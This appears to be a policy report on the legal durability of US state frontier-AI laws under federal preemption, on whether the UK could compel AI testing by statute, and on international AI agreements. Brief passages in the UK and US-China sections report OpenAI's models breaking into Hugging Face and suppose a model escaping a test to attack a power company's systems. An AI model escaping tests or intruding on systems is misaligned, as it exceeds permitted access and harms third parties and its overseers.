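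Illinois is more open to challenge because none of the five has its headquarters there, and SB 315 will require yearly audits of work done mostly in other states. The state's best defense is that the labs sell to people in Illinois, as the pork producers sold to Californians. The balancing test would threaten these laws more if states imposed incompatible duties. At present, a lab can meet most of the three laws' requirements by preparing one set of documents and following the shortest reporting deadline.

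### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are lenient when a state requires a business to disclose uncontroversial facts about its products, as long as the duty is not unduly burdensome. They are much stricter when a state requires a company to give an opinion on a disputed subject.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and judgements. A model's release date, its supported languages and a description of the company's own safety procedures are factual. An assessment of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe involves judgement, and a lab could argue that the state is making it take a position in a public controversy.

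Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, would help the lab. In the first, the court blocked a California requirement that online companies assess and report the risk of their services exposing children to harmful content. Those reports would have been largely confidential, so SB 53's summaries to the state are not automatically safe from challenge just because they are private. In the second, weeks later, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies explain how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

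California would reply that those laws concerned judgements about lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns physical danger and the security of a product. SB 53 is also easier to defend because it lets each company choose its own thresholds and wording. The constitutional objection would be stronger if California prescribed a risk scale and made every lab grade its models on it.

I expect the requirements to report incidents and disclose basic product facts to survive a First Amendment challenge, but I am less sure about the requirement to publish risk assessments. A court would normally strike down only the unconstitutional part of a law. A federal disclosure law would face the same objection, since the First Amendment also binds Congress.

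### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order on state AI laws that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by WLF (2026), a legal foundation that generally favours business. The order could not create that standard. The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law, but a president's order does so only if it rests on a power that one of them gives him.

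The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners, and Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas because neither a treaty nor a statute authorized the president to override the state's rules.

The December order therefore works indirectly, by telling the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department set it up in January 2026. The task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate trade, conflicts with federal rules or is otherwise unlawful, but a judge must still apply the tests above.

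The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and to deny the states that have them the money left over from a $42 billion broadband programme after networks are built. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. But conditions on federal grants need a basis in statute, and states must know them before accepting the money. The 2021 broadband statute does not make a state's AI laws a condition of funding, so a state that lost money would have a good case. Even if it lost that case, its AI law would remain in force. The practical danger is that legislators would weaken a bill to protect the funds.

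Another instruction in the order, which bears more directly on SB 53, was for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. An agency can do this only within the powers Congress has given it, and the FCC regulates communications, not AI safety. The FCC failed in a similar attempt after it gave up most of its own rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. It tried to stop states from writing their own, but a federal appeals court rejected that blanket ban in 2019, and California's rules survived.

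The administration's other efforts have mostly concerned bias and content. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) describes a July proposal that singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, but this one coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

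### Lawsuits against state AI laws

No lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 was publicly known as of early December 2026. The main known challenges have been to state AI laws on election deepfakes, discrimination, pricing, training data and sexual images.

| State law | Who sued | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's two laws on election deepfakes | A satirist, later joined by X and others | A federal judge struck down both in 2025 |
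| Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes | The same satirist and a state legislator; X separately | Courts refused the first challengers an injunction; no known final ruling for X |
| New York's rule that shops disclose personalised algorithmic pricing | A retail trade association | A federal judge dismissed the suit in October 2025 |
| California's law on publishing summaries of training data | xAI | A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law during the case |
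| Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination | xAI, with the Justice Department on its side | The legislature replaced the law before a court ruled on its validity |
| Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images | xAI, with the Justice Department's support | No known final ruling |

The California deepfake cases show two of the four ways a state AI law can be invalidated. The judge found that one law violated the First Amendment and that the other conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Neither ruling has much bearing on SB 53, which does not restrict what anyone may publish.

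The pricing and training-data cases are closer comparisons because both laws require disclosure. New York's pricing law requires only a one-sentence notice, which is much less work than a risk assessment. California's training-data law is the better comparison, although the judge's refusal to suspend it was not a final decision.

The federal government has supported other challengers more often than it has led challenges itself. In the Minnesota case over nude images, it filed a statement of interest, which lets it advise the court without becoming a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The Colorado case suggests that a lawsuit can succeed without a judgment, since it added to the pressure on legislators already being heavily lobbied to soften the law. Frontier labs have less reason to sue over SB 53, because they already publish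 most of what it requires and suing to avoid describing their safety work would attract bad publicity.

### How the preemption clauses differ

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. It would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems, with some exceptions, such as laws that treat AI like other technology. Senate drafters turned the ban into a condition on federal infrastructure money to comply with the chamber's budget rules. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

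The Senate was less opposed to preemption than that vote suggests. A last-minute compromise had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. Supporters soon tried again. By that November, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). That attempt also failed, and the president signed his order in December.

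The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act proposed a narrower, three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, fine-tuning, and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It exempted laws of general application and rules on "post-deployment activities".

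The word "specifically" is hard to interpret because, as Bullock notes, it has not appeared in earlier preemption statutes, so judges would have no close precedent. He thinks they would look at what a law does and not only at how legislators labelled it, as the Supreme Court did in the 2012 meat case, so a state could not save a training rule by calling it a condition of sale. On that reading, the clause would displace the three frontier laws and parts of a Texas AI law, California's training-data law and Colorado's replacement statute. It might also displace rules on children's chatbots that a company could satisfy only by changing how it trained the model. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) agreed that the three frontier laws could be displaced.

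Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would bar any state requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that merely use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. California's nuisance suit against OpenAI could therefore continue.

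Section 9 lists fewer subjects than the June draft, but it is stricter in one respect because it never expires. It also covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to frontier developers. So a state could not require a smaller company to have its work on catastrophic risks audited, even though no federal audit rule would apply to that company.

The word "new" could cause years of litigation. It might mean duties that a state creates after the federal act, in which case SB 53 would survive, or it might mean any duty beyond those in federal law, whatever its date. The ban on enforcing state laws, as well as adopting them, favours the second reading. The sponsors' summary reportedly lists all three frontier laws among those the bill would displace. Congress could settle the meaning by deleting the word or adding a date.

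Some state duties would survive on either reading. Section 9 does not mention whistleblowers, so California's protections for safety staff should remain. This matters because the bill has none of its own. Section 9 also does not expressly stop a state from requiring particular safeguards, so California might be able to order labs to protect their model weights but not to have an outsider check that they had done so. A lab would argue that an order to protect weights obstructed the federal system, and a court might agree.

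Section 9 would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the federal duty to publish a framework would begin a year later. During that year, a lab might have no legal duty to publish one. If a court struck down the federal system of licensed verifiers, the ban on state audits could remain. Congress could prevent both gaps by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect, and reviving it if the replacement failed.

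In September, Senate negotiators were also considering a draft that would broadly override state AI laws while creating a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. They had not published any text.

The House proposals of 19 November 2026 appear to move the other way, towards a federal floor that leaves stricter state laws in force. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the SAFE AI Act only as an outline, and the revised FRONTIER Act is still just a summary, so it is unclear how firmly either would protect state law. One model is the federal financial privacy statute of 1999, under which a state law is not inconsistent with the federal rules merely because it gives consumers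 greater protection.

### If a state adds an audit

Suppose California amended SB 53 in 2027 to require a yearly outside audit of whether a lab follows its own framework, as Illinois will from 2028. The amendment's validity would depend on which federal preemption clause, if any, was in force.

| Federal law in force | Would the audit be valid? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in early December 2026 | Probably | Only the constitutional limits apply |
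| House moratorium of 2025 | Not enforceable for ten years | An audit regulates AI models |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably not for three years | Most of the audit concerns work before deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | No, with no end date | The clause names outside audits |
| A true federal floor | Yes, unless a lab could not obey both laws | Stricter state duties remain |

Under the Senate's version of the moratorium, unlike the House's, California could have enforced the audit but would have risked losing federal money.

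Under the June draft, California could try to save part of the amendment by limiting the audit to what happens after release, such as how a lab monitors misuse and responds to incidents. The audit would then omit training and testing before release, when much of the danger arises.

Section 9 leaves no such opening if the audit concerns catastrophic risk, because the section covers deployment as well as development. A 2027 audit rule would be "new" in either sense, so the ambiguity does not change the result here. It matters more for Illinois, which enacted its audit rule in July 2026. That rule would survive if "new" refers to the date of the law.

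If federal law set only a minimum standard, a lab could object to a state audit only if it actually conflicted with the federal one, and having to pay two auditors would not be enough. A conflict could arise if a federal rule let only licensed firms see certain classified material while a state rule required that auditors see everything. The state rule would then have to give way on that point.

### The case for one national rule

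Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to satisfy 50 legislatures. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The White House made a broader argument in March 2026, according to Biometric Update. It said states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

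For the leading labs, cost is the weakest part of this case. If each of the three frontier laws cost a lab $10 million a year, probably an overestimate, the $30 million total would equal about seven hours of Anthropic's recent spending on computing. Costs could matter more to smaller developers, particularly under laws on hiring, lending or chatbots, which vary more than the frontier laws do.

Consistency is a better argument for preemption. A lab can often comply with several state laws by following the strictest, but this lets one state set policy for the whole country. Voters in Texas had no say in the Illinois audit SpaceXSI must undergo. Repeated audits would also give more outsiders access to sensitive systems, and a single federal auditor could be safer. Opponents can reply that these concerns justify displacing state rules that conflict or duplicate each other, but not removing a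 state duty with no federal equivalent.

The argument about China depends on state rules slowing American labs enough to matter. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident does not delay training. A state power to halt releases might, and a delay of several months could use up much of the American lead. But a theft of model weights could erase that lead immediately, so rules that improve security may help the United States compete.

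### The case for a federal floor

States have moved faster than Congress. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature. CSIS describes the states as laboratories whose experiments could serve as a model for federal legislation. This has already happened to some extent. Bullock finds that parts of the June draft copied SB 53 almost word for word. A federal ceiling would end state experiments in the areas it covered.

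A federal floor would also let states respond if federal law proved weak. If the Commerce Department wrote undemanding framework rules, New York could demand more detail. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for mandatory government standards that states could exceed. A critic quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected that the June draft would replace a state floor with a federal ceiling.

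Bullock is mainly concerned about future state laws. He expects AI's risks to grow and states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Even a temporary ban on state AI laws would block them in those years. Because Congress finds it hard to legislate, a modest federal law might also stay unchanged long after it became inadequate.

The practical objection to a federal floor is that states lack the staff and secret information needed to supervise frontier labs, so their freedom to go further may be worth less than a competent federal regulator. A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general has urged Congress to establish comprehensive AI rules immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). But Congress could create that regulator and still let states go further.

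The political reply is stronger, because many Republicans want preemption in return for accepting federal duties, and a bill without it might fail in the Senate or be vetoed. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) warned that the dispute could block legislation the country needs. WLF, on the other side, concludes that preemption itself will require a bipartisan compromise. Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 makes a broad ceiling less likely, but supporters of a floor will still need Republican votes.

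Bullock would accept Congress displacing state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting only where it replaced them with strong federal rules. Section 9 comes closer to this than the June draft because it names those same subjects. To meet the condition fully, Congress would have to limit the clause to companies with federal duties and make it lapse if those duties were delayed or struck down. Even then, states could no longer correct weak rules in those three areas, so the value of the arrangement would depend heavily on how well the Commerce Department did its job.

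## Could the United Kingdom bind frontier developers by statute?

No British court can strike down an Act of Parliament, and no higher legislature can displace one. A UK statute on frontier AI would therefore not face the main threats to the American state laws. The governing party promised such a statute in 2024, but none exists. The UK relies instead on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with their developers' consent.

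### From the manifesto to December 2026

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). Later that month, the government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out its plans for legislation, but it named no AI bill.

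In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the labs' voluntary testing agreements binding. The bill was delayed in early 2025, and by June he was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, for the next session of Parliament. That session opened in 2026, but in mid-October Rough found that the government had still not introduced legislation to regulate the labs.

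The government's statements that autumn were mixed. In September, a government spokesperson conceded that existing rules might not always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to a parliamentary committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). But at Labour's conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

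Narayan argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese called this an overstatement. Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their work without permission, but this is not a ban on training. British copyright law also does little about training abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

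On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The government wants to seek international safeguards first, through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has kept open the option of acting at home before those talks finish.

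### Powers already enacted or before Parliament

Two other pieces of legislation touch on AI safety, though neither is the promised frontier law.

| Measure | Status | What it could do to a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Law; ministers had not used its AI powers by mid-October 2026 | Let ministers make AI safety rules, mainly about illegal AI-generated content |
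| AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government amendment, tabled 19 October 2026 | Let ministers investigate and regulate AI-related cyber risks |
| Frontier AI bill promised in 2024 | No bill introduced | Impose duties on makers of the most powerful models |

The cyber clause is the more important of the two measures. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause as a way to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

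Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, reads it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model. She also objects that the government added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it.

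If Smith is right, the government has sought a power to compel some testing while telling the public that compulsory testing would be counterproductive. The two positions are compatible only if ministers intend to use the power narrowly. The clause is in a bill about the security of networks and essential services, so it would be a poor basis for requiring tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Ministers who used it for that would risk losing in court, because British judges can quash regulations that go beyond the Act that authorises them.

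### What happens if a lab refuses a test

The government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It mainly tests new models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. It has expertise that few governments can match, and the labs have continued to give it access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

No statute entitles the AI Security Institute (AISI) to access developers' models. The government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are statements of intent that no court would enforce. If a lab refused to hand over a model, AISI could not demand a copy, enter the lab's offices, delay the release or impose a fine. Ministers could complain publicly or stop buying the lab's products. The data protection regulator could investigate the lab's use of personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator,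 could act if a chatbot broke online safety law, but neither could order a general test for catastrophic risk.

A lab could also restrict testing in ways less visible than an outright refusal. It could offer access only two days before release, supply a version that differed from the final product, or limit which tests AISI ran. AISI might then have to choose between an inadequate test and none. There is some precedent, since most of the developers that promised access at Bletchley in 2023 were reportedly slow to provide it.

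In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but stressed that AISI is not a regulator. The committee found that cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The company would therefore still decide whether to release a model, even if AISI's tests were perfect.

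### What a statute could add

A right of access would be the simplest change. The law could require a developer to give AISI its model, its own test results, and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Testers need that version to find out what a user could do after getting round the safeguards. Ofcom already has comparable powers over online platforms. Under the Online Safety Act 2023 it can demand information from companies based abroad and fine them up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Senior managers can face prosecution if their company fails to answer.

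That right would be of little use if AISI learned about a model on the day of its release. A second duty could require developers to notify AISI, perhaps 30 days before they release a model or before their staff begin to use it widely inside the company. This would be much less intrusive than a licence, because the developer could still release the model on the thirtieth day, whatever AISI found, unless the law also gave someone the power to stop it.

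A duty to report incidents would fill another gap. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the government announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to Rough. The team can help victims but cannot make a lab disclose a break-in that nobody else has noticed. Parliament could require labs to report whenever a model escaped a test or someone stole its weights, even if nobody had been hurt, which the American state laws make a condition for reporting.

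The committee also lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law. Members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, as Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. A British order could close a data centre in Wales or cut off British customers, but it could not physically stop a model running in Texas.

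### How far a British law would reach

Parliament can legally regulate the American and Chinese companies that make most of the leading models, but it would have difficulty making them obey. The Online Safety Act already covers foreign services with enough British users. The committee is therefore too pessimistic about the law when it describes these companies as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach.

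A company with little to lose in Britain can resist a British regulator. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. The leading AI labs would find it harder to refuse because they have British staff, paying customers and government contracts to protect.

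Google DeepMind is the frontier developer most exposed to a UK statute because it runs its research from London. British officials could question its leaders and inspect its offices, and moving thousands of researchers would be slow and expensive. But its parent company is in California, and Google could move some decisions, records or training runs there. A statute would need to bind the whole corporate group, or the British subsidiary could truthfully say that it did not control the model.

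OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXSI also have offices in London. These give the government a place to serve legal demands and some assets to enforce a fine against, but much less control over training. For these four labs, the effectiveness of a British law would depend mainly on their wish to keep selling in the UK. The UK has about 69 million people, less than a sixth of the EU's population, so losing its market is a weaker threat than losing the EU's.

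The government's main objection to legislating is that Britain could lose access to frontier models. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reynolds said a legal step with that result would be counterproductive, and that he applied the same argument to compulsory testing. The loss could be serious because British companies need good models to find and fix weaknesses in their software, and attackers might keep their access when defenders lost theirs.

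The available figures suggest a smaller effect than Smith's warning implies. He cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction, but Britain had no frontier AI statute, so its 7 per cent must have causes other than such a law. All the EU's additional AI, privacy and competition law was associated with a difference of only four percentage points.

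The comparison is inconclusive because labs have more reason to tolerate rules in a larger market. A British duty to wait for official approval could well make them launch in the UK last. A duty to give notice and allow a test is less likely to do so, since four of the five leading labs have already agreed to send the EU a report on each new model. If Parliament accepted the same report, labs would have little extra paperwork.

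The committee also makes an economic case for legislation. It estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but says people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. This is plausible after the summer's incidents, though the estimate does not show how much of that gain a safety law would secure.

The US government is a separate obstacle, as its June export controls on Anthropic's models showed. An Act of Parliament could not make an American company hand over a model if doing so would be a crime in the United States, so British testers would still need US permission even if UK law required the test.

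### Would compulsion damage cooperation?

The case against compulsory testing is that AISI could lose the help it gets from willing labs. A lab's engineers can explain how they trained a model, point out weaknesses that an outsider would take weeks to find, and help testers remove its safeguards. It is much easier for a law to make a company hand over a model than to make its staff candid. If AISI's findings could lead to a fine, the lab's lawyers would want to review every answer, and staff might stop volunteering their concerns.

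AISI also has limited means to manage without that help. Its annual funding is £80 million, according to Business Quarter, roughly what Anthropic spends on computing in a day. With so few resources relative to the companies, it would struggle to examine models whose developers supplied only the legal minimum.

These are good reasons to draft a law carefully, but other industries suggest that compulsion and cooperation can coexist. British banks must be open and cooperative with their regulators, who can also compel them to produce documents. Banks still volunteer information, partly because concealing it would cause them more trouble later. In aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence, but its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and a separate body regulates airlines. Parliament could likewise keep AISI as the tester and give another authority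 the power to impose fines.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, said the day before Reynolds spoke that she wanted independent evaluation before release to become an established requirement for advanced AI, according to Business Quarter. She cited aviation and medicines, two industries in which the law makes safety assessment compulsory.

Supporters of a statute also point out that voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most. A lab has little reason to refuse a routine test that it expects its model to pass. It has more reason to refuse if a competitor is about to launch, its own tests have found something alarming, or an earlier AISI report embarrassed it. New owners or executives might also dislike the arrangement. AISI's good record so far comes mostly from cases in which companies gave up little by cooperating, so it is weak evidence of what they would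 do under pressure.

A reserve power would preserve most of the benefits of cooperation. AISI could still agree the timing and scope of tests with each lab, and ministers could order access only if those talks failed. The possibility of an order would strengthen AISI's position in the talks, even if ministers never issued one. The power would also protect a lab that wanted to cooperate from losing time to a competitor that did not.

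### Quick to pass and quick to repeal

A British government can legislate very quickly once it decides to. In April 2025 Parliament took a single day to pass a law allowing ministers to take control of British Steel's blast furnaces. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, but by convention it does not vote down a measure promised in the governing party's manifesto, and Labour's manifesto promised to regulate frontier AI developers. The long delay is therefore the government's choice. In October Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

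The same simplicity makes a British law easy to remove. A later government with a majority in the Commons could repeal it, and the next general election is due by August 2029. Parliament passed the law declaring Rwanda a safe country for asylum seekers in April 2024 and, after a change of government, repealed it by the end of 2025. No constitutional rule would protect an AI law from repeal, though it might last longer if the labs had adapted to it.

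American pressure could weaken a UK statute sooner. In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain over wider trade disputes, including one about the UK's tax on digital companies. A British government that depended on American models, chips and investment might respond to similar pressure by keeping a safety law but barely enforcing it.

Much would depend on how Parliament wrote the law. If an Act only allows ministers to make rules, they can leave that power unused indefinitely, and the AI powers in the Crime and Policing Act were still unused in October. If the Act itself required developers to give notice, allow tests and report incidents, a later government would have to ask Parliament to remove those duties.

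## Can an international agreement put duties on AI companies?

The British government wants to try an international agreement first. Such an agreement could cover nearly all frontier developers if it included the United States and China. But as of early December 2026, no treaty in force set duties for frontier developers, and the only general treaty on AI had one known ratification.

### From signature to a company's duty

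Suppose the United States and China wanted to stop companies from training very large models without approval. Their diplomats would negotiate a treaty and their leaders would sign it. Signing does not yet commit a state to carry out the treaty, only to avoid undermining it in the meantime.

A country commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, which is 67 if all 100 take part. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature decides. In Britain, ministers must first put the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can repeatedly delay ratification.

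Even after the treaty came into force, an AI lab would probably have no new duty until Congress passed a statute that defined the offence, chose a regulator and set penalties. Some treaties take effect in American courts without a statute, but those that create crimes or spend public money do not. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation did not bind Texas's courts because Congress had never implemented it.

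Congress can take a long time to pass the law that implements a treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing statute until October 1998. For those 18 months, the United States had promised to let international inspectors into private chemical plants but lacked a full legal system for doing so.

### What a president can promise without the Senate

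Presidents make most US international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Some of these executive agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers. Others rest on an ordinary statute, which needs only a majority in each chamber, subject to the Senate's rules on ending debate. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by statute in 1993, with a Senate vote of 61 to 38, which was short of two-thirds.

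A president acting alone could agree to share test results with China, warn it of a dangerous incident or coordinate export licences, because existing law allows all three. The June 2026 export-control directive against Anthropic showed how forceful those powers can be. But no federal statute forbids a company from training a large model, so a president could not create that prohibition just by promising it to China.

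Executive agreements are also easy to leave. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without the Senate, President Trump left it, President Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Senate approval gives limited protection, since presidents have also withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A statute that implements a treaty normally stays in force until Congress repeals it, so for a lab the domestic law would be more durable than the international agreement.

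### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding treaty of its kind, covering AI systems from design to decommissioning.

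The Convention is much stricter about governments than about companies. Each party must apply its principles, such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must address the risks, either by applying the same principles or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice.

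The declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, show how much freedom the convention leaves states in dealing with private companies. Norway will apply the principles to them. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but didn't specify any. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, which already binds any lab that supplies a model in Europe, so EU ratification adds almost nothing to labs' duties.

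The Convention also has broad exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. The national security exemption applies to particular activities, so a government could exempt an intelligence agency's use of a model while the public chatbot built on the same model remained covered. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of a lab's work before release would therefore fall outside the Convention.

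Nothing in the text is specific to frontier models. It has no compute threshold and does not require companies to publish a safety framework, protect model weights or accept an audit. The provision closest to such duties requires governments to adopt measures for identifying and reducing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, but they decide whether to impose one.

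By late October 2026 the Convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026). European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had first consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

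BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the Convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and then a three-month wait before it takes effect. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a Council member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member countries. Even if all four came in December 2026, the Convention could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

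US ratification might not change much for frontier AI developers. The US government could declare that its existing laws were appropriate measures, and the other parties could discuss its reports but could not fine it or any company.

### Summits and the United Nations

Governments have been more willing to create forums than duties.

| Process | What governments agreed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
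| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | None; the United States and Britain declined to sign |
| New Delhi AI summit, February 2026 | A declaration on sharing AI's benefits and on trustworthy AI | None |
| UN scientific panel | Forty experts who report each year on AI's risks and opportunities | A UN resolution created it; its findings bind nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A yearly meeting of governments and others | No power to make rules |
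| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Talks about risks and benefits, and a way to communicate about incidents | A political commitment |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | A political commitment |

The summits now focus less on severe risks, the concern that led to the Seoul commitments. The United States supported the New Delhi declaration after not supporting the Paris statement, but the declaration placed very few demands on its endorsers.

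The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. It limited both to non-military AI and told the panel not to prescribe policy. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against the appointments. The Assembly scheduled the first two Dialogue meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

A panel without powers can still help governments reach a treaty. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later. But that convention set no binding emission limits for states, let alone companies, and after three decades of further reports, governments have not created a system that can punish a large country for missing its targets. Shared evidence helps governments that already want to agree, but it does little to persuade one that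 objects to international control, as the Trump administration does.

### Talks between the United States and China

The most important talks are between the US and China, whose companies build nearly all the leading models. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. The Biden administration held one in Geneva in 2024.

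During Xi's visit to Washington in September, China and the US made two firmer commitments. They would hold another round of talks by November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that both sides confirmed the plan but that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's state news agency still called it "AI" in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

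A channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could help. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

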